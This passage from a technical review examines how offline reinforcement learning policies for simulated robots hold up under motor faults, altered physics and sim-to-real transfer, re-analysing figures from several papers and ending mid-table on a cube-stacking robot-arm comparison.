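Derman and colleagues also work out which penalty would cover uncertain dynamics. If the rewards and transitions can vary within balls of radius $\alpha^r$ and $\alpha^P$ around their nominal values, the penalty at a state is

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha^r+\gamma\,\alpha^P\,\|v\|\big)$$

where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities at that state and $v$ is the list of values of all states. Uncertain dynamics bring in $\|v\|$ because a wrong turn costs more when more value is at stake. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the later journal version, keeps this dependence on both policy and value. On a grid of 25 cells, the penalty gave the same values as an explicit worst-case calculation in 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8.

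This formula does not include the behavior policy. The norm $\|\pi_s\|$ is largest, at 1, for a policy that always takes the same action, and falls to 0.71 for an even choice between two, so the penalty favors policies that spread their choices over several actions. Pulling a policy toward an expert that did nearly the same thing every time has the opposite effect. The theory also limits the size of the changes. With 25 states and $\gamma=0.99$, the conditions that Derman and colleagues use to make their learning rule converge keep $\alpha^P$ below about 0.002.

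Randomness is also the source of robustness in Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. One of their theorems varies the reward, and another varies the dynamics, which makes it the closest of these results to a proof about changed physics. It comes with conditions. To do well on a positive reward $r$ over a range of dynamics, the learner must train on a more pessimistic reward,

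$$\bar r(s,a,s')=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}[s'|s,a]$$

where $T$ is here the number of steps in an episode and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next state. The logarithm punishes very low rewards heavily. Maximizing $\bar r$ plus the entropy bonus then maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return. For discrete actions, the permitted amount of change is at least the number of steps times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger guarantee.

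Their experiments with online learners fit this account. In one, a simulated arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the experimenters moved the puck after 20 steps. All the policies did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy bonus still did well when the puck was moved farther. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. At shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded and the standard one failed. The maximum-entropy policies had learned several routes to the goal, and some of these still worked after the change.

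The theorem does not cover a penalty toward a behavior policy. An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward choosing all actions equally often, which for ten actions means an entropy of 2.30. If an expert chose one of the ten 97 per cent of the time and the others equally often, a clone of that expert would have an entropy of only 0.20, and a correspondingly smaller guarantee at best. TD3+BC trains a deterministic policy, which has no randomness. The actor-critic version of CQL does include an entropy bonus in its actor's training, but its critic also penalizes unfamiliar actions, and the algorithm doesn't train on $\bar r$.

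Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their permitted set differs from those usually used in robust control, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the usual sets. Derman and colleagues add that the link to changed dynamics holds for specific sets and is only a bound, whereas their own result is an equality.

### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) report that offline pessimism does provide one kind of robustness, to wrong rewards. They trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, some algorithms still learned to move well with these rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true reward.

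Their explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem. It maximizes whatever reward it has, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\text{ is outside the data}\big]\Big]\le 0$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The policy must therefore remain within the data for the whole episode, which takes planning and not just familiar actions. In most Hopper and Walker2d datasets, recording stops when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to be better ones, and staying within the data means staying upright. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps. There, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning.

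Li and colleagues vary the reward in their experiments, but not the dynamics. They count closeness to the behavior policy as one form of pessimism, but they don't list CQL, IQL or TD3+BC among the algorithms that meet the conditions of their proof. In the experiments, IQL tolerated wrong rewards better than CQL, which failed almost completely on every Walker2d dataset.

The results still suggest some robustness to changed physics, since a policy trained to avoid leaving the data might also resist a disturbance that pushes it out. But the expectation in the constraint uses $T$, the recorded dynamics. Li and colleagues illustrate their theory with a grid in which an agent must reach a key without touching lava. A recorded cell beside the lava satisfies the constraint as well as one in the middle of the floor, so if the agent always moves exactly as commanded, it has no reason to leave a margin.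 A sideways wind absent from the data could then blow it into the lava on its first pass. If the recorded dynamics had included gusts, the same constraint would have favored a path further from the lava, with a margin sized for those gusts.

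## Do offline policies lose more than online-trained ones when motors misbehave?

The most direct evidence comes from the motor-scaling experiments of Ayabe and colleagues, who compared three offline algorithms with three online ones on three simulated robots. Under random faults, the offline policies lost slightly more of their return than the online ones. Under the most damaging fault that a search found for each policy, the offline policies lost far more than the online ones on HalfCheetah and Ant, while every policy's return collapsed on Hopper.

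### The policies and the faults

The offline group consists of TD3+BC, IQL and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed BCQ in their paper on extrapolation error. It trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones. In these experiments, BCQ drew 100 proposals per state, adjusted each by at most 0.05, and took the one with the highest estimated value.

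All three offline algorithms learned from D4RL expert data. Ayabe and colleagues describe each expert dataset as a million trajectories, but the D4RL datasets of Fu and colleagues typically hold a million steps, up to a thousand times less experience. The online algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, learned by interacting with the unaltered simulator. TD3+BC modifies TD3, so those two form the closest offline-online pair.

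Each trained policy then ran for 1,000 episodes in each condition. The perturbed conditions used the fixed motor scaling described earlier, up to 30 per cent in either direction for Hopper and HalfCheetah and up to 50 per cent for Ant. Hopper has three motors, HalfCheetah six and Ant eight.

### Searching for the worst fault

The adversarial condition uses a search that the same group developed earlier to find a robot's weak joints without access to its policy network (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022, *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*). The search needs only a simulator and the returns it produces, so it works on any policy, however it was trained.

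Differential evolution, the search outlined earlier, starts here with 15 random faults for each motor. It builds each challenger to an existing fault from

$$v = d_{\text{best}} + F\,(d_1 - d_2)$$

where $d_{\text{best}}$ is the most damaging fault so far, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two others, and $F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the best fault for Hopper so far is (−0.25, 0.10, 0.20), the two others are (0.05, −0.10, 0.20) and (−0.15, 0.10, −0.10), and $F=0.6$. The sum is (−0.13, −0.02, 0.38), and the 30 per cent limit cuts the last number to 0.30. The challenger takes each of these numbers with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps the old fault's number for that motor, with at least one number always new. As the population converges, the differences shrink, so the search makes large moves early and fine adjustments later.

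Running 30 generations against a single Ant policy takes 360,000 simulated episodes at 100 episodes per challenger, the number used in the original version.

Otomo and colleagues first tried the search on an Ant trained online with PPO. It found more damaging faults than random search or numerical gradient descent did in the same computing time. The worst fault within the 50 per cent limit strongly disturbed three legs and barely affected the fourth. It increased the torque in the leg that did most of the walking, which pushed the robot upwards and tended to make it fall. Online training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness.

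A simulated humanoid with 17 motors lost almost no return under the same attack. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it learned how not to fall because it fell so often during training. They also suggest that changes in joint torque may affect its walking less because fewer of its feet touch the ground. They did not test either explanation.

Random faults seldom come close to the worst one. Suppose the most damaging fault for HalfCheetah sets each of its six motors to a particular extreme of its range. The chance that a random fault puts every motor within a tenth of its range from that extreme is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. A thousand random episodes would almost certainly not include a fault that close.

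### Random faults

The table gives average returns under nominal physics, random faults and adversarial faults, in that order.

| Policy | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 2,371 / 1,556 / 282 | 11,414 / 8,036 / 244 | 4,511 / 3,102 / −1,129 |
| TD3+BC | 3,597 / 2,027 / 424 | 11,713 / 9,034 / 1,227 | 4,715 / 3,317 / −1,209 |
| IQL | 1,631 / 1,290 / 421 | 9,316 / 6,198 / 313 | 4,175 / 2,851 / −1,503 |
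| **Offline average** | 2,533 / 1,624 / 376 | 10,814 / 7,756 / 595 | 4,467 / 3,090 / −1,280 |
| PPO | 2,529 / 1,456 / 346 | 6,822 / 6,579 / 5,985 | 5,698 / 4,975 / 2,654 |
| SAC | 3,148 / 1,945 / 445 | 7,664 / 5,610 / 2,841 | 6,070 / 4,226 / 942 |
| TD3 | 3,439 / 2,706 / 487 | 7,076 / 5,801 / 3,713 | 5,154 / 3,349 / 685 |
| **Online average** | 3,039 / 2,036 / 426 | 7,187 / 5,997 / 4,180 | 5,641 / 4,183 / 1,427 |

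Dividing each group's perturbed average by its nominal average gives the retained return.

| Robot | Random, offline | Random, online | Adversarial, offline | Adversarial, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 64% | 67% | 15% | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | 72% | 83% | 6% | 58% |
| Ant | 69% | 74% | below zero | 25% |

Under random faults, the online group keeps more of its return on all three robots, by 3, 12 and 5 percentage points. These gaps are small enough to depend on which algorithms are in each group. Without PPO, the online group keeps 71 per cent on Hopper, 77 on HalfCheetah and 67 on Ant, which puts the offline group slightly ahead on Ant. Averaging the three policies' separate percentages, instead of dividing the group averages, reverses the order on Hopper, with 67 per cent for offline and 66 for online.

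The results for TD3 and TD3+BC are also inconsistent. TD3 keeps more than TD3+BC on Hopper (79 per cent against 56) and HalfCheetah (82 against 77), but less on Ant (65 against 70).

In absolute terms, the offline group still outruns the online group on a randomly faulty HalfCheetah, with an average of 7,756 against 5,997.

### Worst-case faults

The adversarial results on HalfCheetah and Ant are much clearer. On HalfCheetah, the least robust online policy, SAC, still has a return of 2,841, more than twice the 1,227 of the best offline policy. On Ant, all three online policies have positive returns and all three offline ones have negative returns. The offline policies do considerably worse than standing still, which would collect a bonus of 1 per step, or roughly 1,000 per episode. Because the two groups don't overlap on either robot, the online policies rank higher however the returns are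 averaged or scaled.

Hopper shows no such gap, but the test there may be too harsh to reveal one. Every policy scores between 282 and 487. TD3+BC normally earns about 3.6 per step, so a return of 424 corresponds to about 120 of a possible 1,000 steps. When every robot falls this early, we can't tell from the returns which policy would have coped better with a milder fault.

Fitting a separate fault to each policy is appropriate for measuring the worst case over a range of faults, since the worst setting for one gait may be harmless to another. The results therefore don't show how the policies would all perform on one particular broken robot. The search may also miss the true minimum, so each adversarial return is only an upper limit on the policy's worst-case return, and a policy could look robust because its weak point was hard to find.

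A later experiment shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) attacked the TD3+BC policies by changing the motor scaling at every step, within the same limits as before. Each change consisted of five small adjustments in the direction that most reduced the critic's value estimate. The results below are normalized scores.

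| Robot | No fault | Worst fixed fault | Fault changing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 12.1 | 35.2 |
| Ant | 119.9 | −21.0 | 72.1 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, the attack that changed the fault at every step did much less harm than the best fixed attack. It therefore fell well short of the worst case, since an attacker who can change the fault at every step can also leave it fixed. One likely reason is that the critic, trained on expert data, misjudges the effect of commands outside that data. A tester who used only this attack would have judged the offline Ant policy fairly robust.

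### Claims that go beyond the figures

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are "significantly more vulnerable to both random and adversarial perturbations" than online methods. Their figures support this for adversarial faults on HalfCheetah and Ant, but show no difference on Hopper. Under random faults, the offline methods are only slightly more vulnerable on average.

When faults are absent or random, the offline policies match or beat the online ones on average on HalfCheetah. On Ant, the offline average is 21 per cent lower without faults and 26 per cent lower with random ones, so the paper's claim that offline policies match or beat online ones on both is too favourable to the offline methods.

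The offline policies kept 64 to 72 per cent of their return on average under random faults that were not slight, despite a further warning that an offline policy may fail "under even slight real-world noise". When Ayabe and colleagues reduced the limit for Ant from 50 to 30 per cent, the offline group kept 90 per cent of its return under random faults. They also mention motor lag as a likely cause of catastrophic failure, but none of their tests includes a delay.

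Their broadest claim is that the weakness is intrinsic to offline learning and does not depend on the robot or the simulator. The contrast between Hopper and the other two robots makes this doubtful. The effect of offline learning is also hard to separate from the effect of the training data, since the same algorithms held up much better under the worst-case search on Ant and HalfCheetah when they learned from lower-grade D4RL data.

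### How many training runs?

Ayabe and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each policy. Their standard deviations describe variation across 1,000 test episodes. For TD3+BC on Hopper under random faults, the standard deviation is 1,394, which gives a standard error of about 44 for the average. The average is precise enough for the policy they tested, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would produce a similar policy.

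The follow-up paper suggests that for IQL on Hopper it would not. Ayabe and colleagues retrained IQL on the expert data in five independent runs and report normalized scores of 107.6 without faults, 46.9 under random faults and 15.8 under adversarial ones. They also list the old TD3+BC results on the same scale, where a return of 3,597 corresponds to 111.1 and a return of 424 to 13.7. One point is therefore about 32.6 in return, so the new IQL scores can be compared directly with the earlier IQL results.

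| IQL on Hopper | No fault | Random | Adversarial | Retained, random | Retained, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 1,631 | 1,290 | 421 | 79% | 26% |
| Follow-up, converted | about 3,480 | about 1,510 | about 490 | 43% | 14% |

The new nominal return is more than double the old one, which was only about half the expert level. Fu and colleagues had found that offline algorithms can match the behavior policy when they learn from expert data, but an unlucky run or different settings could explain the low figure. Either way, the first paper's IQL looked robust on Hopper mainly because its nominal return was already low.

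With the new IQL results, the offline group keeps 54 per cent of its return on Hopper under random faults, instead of 64. The online group keeps 67 per cent, so the gap grows from 3 points to 13. Under adversarial faults, the offline group now keeps 13 per cent, still about level with the online group's 14. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the new IQL results change the group percentages by only about a point.

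A follow-up by the same group partially replicates the original study. It reuses the earlier TD3+BC results, and its online baseline was trained with adversarial faults present, so it can't confirm the original figures for ordinary online training. It does support the finding that IQL's performance collapses under worst-case faults, with scores of 4.9 on HalfCheetah and −24.0 on Ant. Online fine-tuning with faults present recovered much of the lost performance.

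### Unequal starting points

Some of the offline policies' fragility on HalfCheetah could come from running at the expert's speed rather than from training without a simulator. They learned from an expert that runs very fast, and a fast gait may leave less margin for error. Under nominal physics, they score 50 per cent higher than the online policies. The online SAC policy reached only about 64 on the D4RL scale, where the reference expert scores 100.

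This can't explain the Ant results, where the online policies earn more than the offline ones before any fault and also keep more afterwards. The online SAC policy scores about 152 on the D4RL scale, well above the reference expert. Online training on Ant may have produced policies that are better in general, including in their robustness to faults.

The fault sizes tested also favor a large gap. Ayabe and colleagues chose the limits based on how offline policies trained on expert data failed as the faults grew. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the damage levelled off once the faults reached around 30 per cent. On Ant, they chose 50 per cent, where returns fell below zero. At the 30 per cent limit, the offline Ant policies still averaged 1,689 under the worst-case search, or 38 per cent of their nominal return. Ayabe and colleagues published no online results for Ant at that limit, so the size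 of the gap there is unknown.

The comparison omits two important offline learners, CQL and behavior cloning. CQL, which penalizes the critic directly, might behave differently from the three methods tested. Without behavior cloning, we can't tell whether the offline algorithms are more fragile than simple imitation of the same expert. Testing the expert itself would also be useful. If the SAC policy that generated the HalfCheetah data also collapsed under the worst-case search, the offline algorithms would merely have copied a fragile gait.

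Offline methods can also differ from each other by more than the gap between offline and online-trained policies under random faults. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) compares three methods that combine data from two versions of an environment with different dynamics. Under the strongest "min Q" perturbations, which target the estimated action value, performance fell by 38 per cent for the paper's own method and by 74 and 84 per cent for the other two. *DR-SAC* (2025) includes CQL and tests random noise in the actuators, but it compares only offline learners, so it can't measure the gap with online training.

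### Comparing offline policies with their own teacher

Lesy, Mercelis and Anwar (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vessel Navigation*, included the missing control, an online-trained policy, and found no robustness gap between it and the offline policies. They trained a SAC agent online to steer a simulated cargo vessel through a port, then trained BC and CQL on 500,000 transitions recorded from that agent. They tested all three policies under the same changes to the vessel.

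One of the changes amounts to a motor fault. In this simulator, the change in the vessel's rate of rotation at each step is

$$\text{rudder command}\times\text{turn rate}\times\text{time step}$$

so halving the turn rate from its nominal value of 70 has the same effect as halving every rudder command. Lesy and colleagues varied the turn rate across roughly two orders of magnitude, far beyond the 30 or 50 per cent in the legged-robot tests. They also varied the vessel's mass, which changes how quickly it speeds up and slows down.

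With unchanged physics, the vessel reached its goal without a collision in 66.3 per cent of episodes under SAC, 70.6 per cent under BC and 68.4 per cent under CQL. With 500 episodes each, these differences could easily be chance. As the turn rate and mass moved away from their nominal values, the success rates of the offline policies, BC and CQL, stayed close to SAC's. A lower turn rate left the number of collisions fairly stable for all three policies, but a higher one caused oversteering and more collisions.

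BC's results closely matched the expert's because it had learned almost the same controller, which responded to the altered rudder in almost the same way. Its mean squared error against the expert's commands was 0.0005, a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. CQL also ended up close to the expert, and its pessimism did no visible harm to its robustness.

The data were probably broader than D4RL's expert recordings, because the simulator generated a new port layout every four episodes. Steering with two controls is also easier than balancing a running robot with six or eight motors, where a small error in one stride can affect the next. Lesy and colleagues did not search for the most damaging combination of changes, so their result doesn't contradict the collapse on HalfCheetah and Ant. But it shows that a policy trained offline can be as robust as the online policy it learned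 from, even when the steering responds very differently than it did in the data.

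## What happens when gravity, mass, stiffness or the real world differs from training?

Offline policies earn less return when gravity, body shape or joint properties change, and larger changes reduce it further. In most tests, training that also prepares for altered dynamics makes the drop smaller. These tests can measure the benefit of caution about dynamics, but they usually compare learners that are equally cautious about actions, so they cannot isolate the effect of that caution.

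### Gravity, body shape and motor gear

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 algorithms under 220 changed settings, 110 for policies trained offline and 110 for policies trained by interaction. Fourteen of the algorithms add a mechanism meant to make the policy robust. The other six are ordinary learners, of which SAC and PPO learn online and four learn offline: IQL, TD3+BC, MOPO (which trains partly on transitions from a learned model of the dynamics) and SynthER (which trains IQL on a dataset enlarged with synthetic transitions).

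On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Chen and colleagues scaled gravity, body shape or motor gear by factors from 0.6 to 1.4, one property at a time. The gear converts a command into torque, so multiplying it by 0.6 leaves the motors at 60 per cent of their strength. Unlike scaling the command, raising the gear increases the maximum torque, and it leaves the effort penalty tied to the original command. These locomotion tests did not search for the most damaging combination of faults.

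The offline algorithms learned the three locomotion tasks from medium-grade datasets of about a million transitions. SAC trained for a million steps in the simulator and PPO for two million. Chen and colleagues trained every algorithm five times and ran each policy for 20 episodes per setting, which limits the influence of any single training run.

The settings fall into four levels by distance from nominal. For the walking robots, the mildest level uses factors of 0.9 and 1.1, and the harshest uses 0.6 and 1.4. Both the ordinary and the robust algorithms scored lower as the changes grew. The robust group stayed ahead on average, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, on a normalized scale like D4RL's.

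Chen and colleagues plot the scores of individual algorithms. They also give a table of the average gains for five families of robust methods, measured in points on the same scale.

| Family | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval | Methods with a matched base | Gain over the average of the six ordinary learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 | +9.5 |
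| Online, altered training environment | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 | +9.6 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, generated future states | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 | +9.8 |

The table also allows a rough comparison of the ordinary learners, assuming that both gain columns average over the same settings. The three methods in the last row all build on IQL. They scored 9.8 points above the six-learner average but only 2.5 above IQL, so IQL must have scored about 7.3 points above that average. In the top row, two methods build on PPO and one on SAC, and the same subtraction puts that mix of online learners about 4.0 points above the average. IQL therefore scored about 3 points higher than that mix under changed physics.

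This does not show that IQL is more robust than online learning, because the two groups were tested on partly different tasks. Both were tested on the three walking robots. The online algorithms were also tested on reaching with a robot arm, crossing a U-shaped maze and driving a car from images, and the offline ones on opening a door with a robotic hand, crossing an open maze and landing a spacecraft. Each task has equal weight, so half of each group's average comes from tasks the other group was not tested on.

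The scoring also favors IQL on two of the offline tasks. For the open maze and the lander, Chen and colleagues set the 100-point mark at IQL's own nominal return, so IQL scores 100 by definition before the physics changes. On the walking robots, 100 is an expert's return, which learners trained on medium-quality data often don't reach.

### Why robust training adds less offline

Robust methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points over their base algorithms online, but at most 3.8 offline. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may not cover the conditions that the perturbations create, and that the conservative updates offline learners use against overestimation may limit what a robust method can add. The second explanation would count against pessimism, but both are tentative, and the experiments vary neither the breadth of the data for a given task nor the strength of the pessimism.

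Other differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. Some online methods train on changed physics. Domain randomization, for example, draws new values for gravity, body shape and gear in every training episode, each between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal for the walking robots. An offline learner with data from a single robot trains without this variation.

Two of the online methods in the top row also trained for about five million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for two million. One of the two has a memory of the last 100 steps, which lets it infer a persistent disturbance. Some of the online gain may come from the extra training and the memory.

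The difference is also statistically uncertain. The interval for the offline methods with an altered learning rule, 0.8 to 6.4, overlaps heavily with the intervals for both online families. The offline interval comes from one method, which doesn't target changed dynamics but trains IQL against an adversary that corrupts the policy's observations. The only offline methods with a matched base that target changed dynamics are the three in the last row, and their interval includes zero.

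The robust variant can score higher under changed physics without retaining a larger share of its return, because it may also score higher on the unchanged robot.

All five offline methods with a matched base build on IQL. TD3+BC appears only as an ordinary learner, and the benchmark doesn't include CQL or behavior cloning. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a critic penalty makes a policy more fragile than plain imitation of the same data.

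Chen and colleagues also combined several changes in one test, with ranges taken from a system for controlling real humanoid robots. They ran Hopper with altered friction, link masses and motor gear, an occasional shove to the torso, noisy torques and a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). They tested the strongest robust offline policy, RORL, a pessimistic learner that smooths its value estimates around recorded states, and the strongest robust online policy, the PPO variant with a memory.

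Both policies fell below half of their nominal scores. The changes to the dynamics lowered the scores most, and the delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall. Training by interaction did not prevent a severe loss in this test.

### Adding caution about dynamics

Panaganti and colleagues ran an experiment that separates caution about dynamics from caution about actions. Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), learns with the robust Bellman operator, which values each action by its worst outcome over a set of possible dynamics. They compared it with fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which repeatedly fits a Q-function to ordinary Bellman targets.

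Panaganti and colleagues built both FQI and RFQI on BCQ, so both choose only among actions that resemble the recorded ones, whereas textbook FQI considers every action. RFQI differs from FQI in that it trains an extra network to find the number $\eta$ in the dual form of the robust operator and uses $\eta$ to compute a more pessimistic target. Any difference between the two policies should therefore come from RFQI's pessimism about dynamics.

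The differences were large in several tests. The returns in the table are approximate.

| Robot and data | Change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed data | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | Joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

RFQI's return on Hopper was almost the same with the altered damping as on the unchanged robot. Panaganti and colleagues also used CartPole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. When each action had a 40 per cent chance of being disturbed, RFQI's return was 75 per cent higher than FQI's.

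FQI's losses show that restricting a policy to familiar actions doesn't make it robust to new joint properties. Panaganti and colleagues ran no offline version without the restriction, so the losses don't show that it causes the fragility. The researchers also ran no version with more pessimism about the data. They drew on both BCQ and a relative, pessimistic Q-learning, which can filter out poorly supported data, but they turned the filter off by setting its threshold to zero.

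In the Hopper experiments with mixed data, TD3 trained online did well near the nominal physics, but its return fell faster than RFQI's as the physics changed more. An offline policy can therefore be more robust than an online one if its training accounts for changed dynamics. On CartPole, RFQI performed about as well as an online method that trained on several versions of the physics.

RFQI's advantage could have a simpler cause than robustness to a set of models. When the dynamics are deterministic and the worst state is worth 0, the robust operator is the same as ordinary learning with the discount factor multiplied by $1-\rho$. Panaganti and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ and found that $\rho=0.5$ worked best on Hopper. If the extra network fitted the data exactly, the effective discount factor would be

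$$0.99\times(1-0.5)=0.495$$

A reward ten steps ahead would then count for less than a thousandth of its value, compared with 90 per cent under the ordinary discount factor of 0.99. The learner would choose among familiar actions almost entirely by their immediate effects. On HalfCheetah, with $\rho=0.3$, the discount factor would be 0.69. Running FQI with the same short horizon would show how much of the gain comes from the horizon alone, but both algorithms used a discount factor of 0.99.

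RFQI also had one more setting to tune than FQI. Panaganti and colleagues tried values of this setting, $\rho$, from 0.2 to 0.6 and kept the best one for each robot.

RFQI seems to have done less well in Chen and colleagues' tests. It belongs to the offline family with an altered learning rule, along with RORL and the observation-adversary version of IQL. The three averaged only 2.9 points above the six-learner average. The IQL version scored 3.8 points above plain IQL, or about 11.1 above the six-learner average, so RFQI and RORL must have averaged about 1.2 points below the six-learner average and some 8.5 below plain IQL. Adding caution about dynamics can improve a base algorithm and still leave it behind a stronger learner without such caution.

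### Pessimism about borrowed data

A related approach, cross-domain offline learning, supplements a target robot's small dataset with data from a similar robot whose dynamics differ. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* introduces one such method, DROCO, and compares it with two earlier ones, IGDF and OTDF, which filter the borrowed data for transitions that suit the target robot. All three train the policy with an offline algorithm such as IQL.

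DROCO adds pessimism to the borrowed transitions. It first trains several models of the target robot's dynamics, each of which predicts a next state $s'_i$ for a borrowed state and action. With IQL as the policy learner, the target for a borrowed transition is

$$r+\gamma\Big[V(s')-\beta\big(V(s')-\min_i V(s'_i)\big)\Big]$$

If the recorded next state is worth 50 and the predicted ones are worth 52, 48 and 44, then $\beta=1$ replaces the 50 with 44, and $\beta=0.5$ replaces it with 47. An action loses value if it might lead to a low-value state on the target robot, even if it worked well on the other robot. Transitions recorded on the target robot keep their ordinary value targets.

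The main comparison uses HalfCheetah with expert data. The borrowed data came from a version of the robot with restricted joint rotation. The table gives normalized scores, and most of the scores under changed physics are derived from the published percentage losses.

| Test condition | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Joint rotation altered, mildest level | 54.4 | below 40 | below 24 |
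| Body shape altered, mildest level | about 39 | about 30 | about 10 |
| Strongest min Q perturbation | about 42 | about 21 | about 8 |

OTDF had the best score on the unchanged robot but scored lower than DROCO in every test with altered physics. After the mildest change to joint rotation, DROCO kept 81 per cent of its score, while the other two methods kept less than half. In these tests, the methods rank the same by retained return as by absolute return, but their scores on the unchanged robot predicted that ranking poorly.

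Like RFQI, the more robust method starts with a learner that already avoids unfamiliar actions and adds pessimism about where an action leads. The comparison includes no online-trained policy or behavior cloning, so it can't show whether the fragility is specific to OTDF and IGDF or common to offline or imitation learning in general.

### The same change with different data

The benefit of robust training also depends on the dataset. When Panaganti and colleagues narrowed the command range on Hopper, RFQI held up better than FQI if both had learned from the mixed dataset. The two performed about equally after training on D4RL's medium data.

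The mixed dataset came from a SAC policy that had trained with its commands limited to 85 per cent of the normal range, and random actions replaced the policy's choices 30 per cent of the time. It probably contained more variety and more behavior suited to a weaker robot. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that robust training may not help when the data don't represent the effects of the changed property. Their two datasets differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show whether the random actions or the limited commands mattered more.

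With medium data, RFQI and FQI also tied on Hopper with stiffer thighs and on HalfCheetah with altered joint damping or friction. But RFQI had one of its largest advantages on Hopper with altered damping, so a result for a joint property on one robot is weak evidence about the same property on another robot.

The DROCO experiments include a test of data quantity. One IGDF policy for the Hopper robot learned from the full D4RL expert dataset and a million steps from a version of the robot with restricted joints. Its score fell by 40.9 per cent under a medium change to joint rotation and by 72.4 per cent under a hard one. A second policy learned from the same million steps but only a tenth of the expert data, and its score fell by more at every level of change.

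The paper attributes the extra loss to overfitting, since a small sample represents the robot's true dynamics less accurately. But cutting the expert data also raised the share of borrowed data, before filtering, from 50% to about 91%, so some of the added fragility could come from training mostly on data from the wrong robot. A random tenth of an expert dataset contains much the same gait as the whole, so the test varies the amount of data more than the range of behavior in it.

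Borrowed data may have helped DROCO handle the kind of change the data included. DROCO lost 19 per cent of its score under the mildest change to joint rotation, which was in the borrowed HalfCheetah data, but 42 per cent under the mildest change to body shape, which was not. The paper attributes the gap to this missing experience, but the mildest changes of each kind may not be equally severe.

### From the simulator to a real robot

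Moving from a simulator to a real robot changes many physical properties at once, including some that the simulator's designers may not have considered. In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) report that a policy less constrained to its data exploited such a property when stacking one cube on another with a robot arm.

The experiments started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The model made 800 recorded attempts in a simulator, of which only about 64 succeeded. Each learning method trained offline on these recordings, then online in the simulator.

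One of the methods was calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), a milder form of CQL that stops lowering an action's value once it reaches the value of a reference policy. If the reference value is 0.3, the penalty lowers an unfamiliar action estimated at 0.7 but leaves one at 0.2 alone. This keeps the scale of the values reasonable, but the critic still learns to give higher values to recorded actions than to others, even if they come from failed attempts.

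RankQ, which Choi and Xu propose as an alternative, trains the critic to put actions in order. In a successful attempt, the recorded action should rank above a slightly altered version, which should rank above a more heavily altered one, with a random action at the bottom. For a pair of actions in which $a^+$ should rank above $a^-$, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)}\big)$$

The loss is only 0.05 if the better action already leads by 3, but 3.05 if it trails by 3, so training pushes much less once the order is right. In a failed attempt, RankQ requires only that the recorded action rank above a random one. Training still pulls the policy towards successful recordings, but much more weakly towards the failures that made up most of the data.

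After enough online training, the RankQ policy learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height. This worked well in the simulator, where cubes hardly bounced, but real cubes did bounce. Choi and Xu had varied the scenes, object positions, lighting, camera and robot pose during training, but their published ranges don't include bounciness, mass or friction. Training therefore did not push the policy toward a gentler placement.

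Choi and Xu ran 72 trials on a real robot arm for each of four policies: the final RankQ policy, an earlier version from 40 per cent of the way through online training, a Cal-QL policy and the starting model.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Average time per real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 43.1% | 14.8 s |
| Cal-QL | 74.3% | 84.7% | 14.8 s |
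| RankQ, 40% of online training | not listed | 88.9% | 13.0 s |
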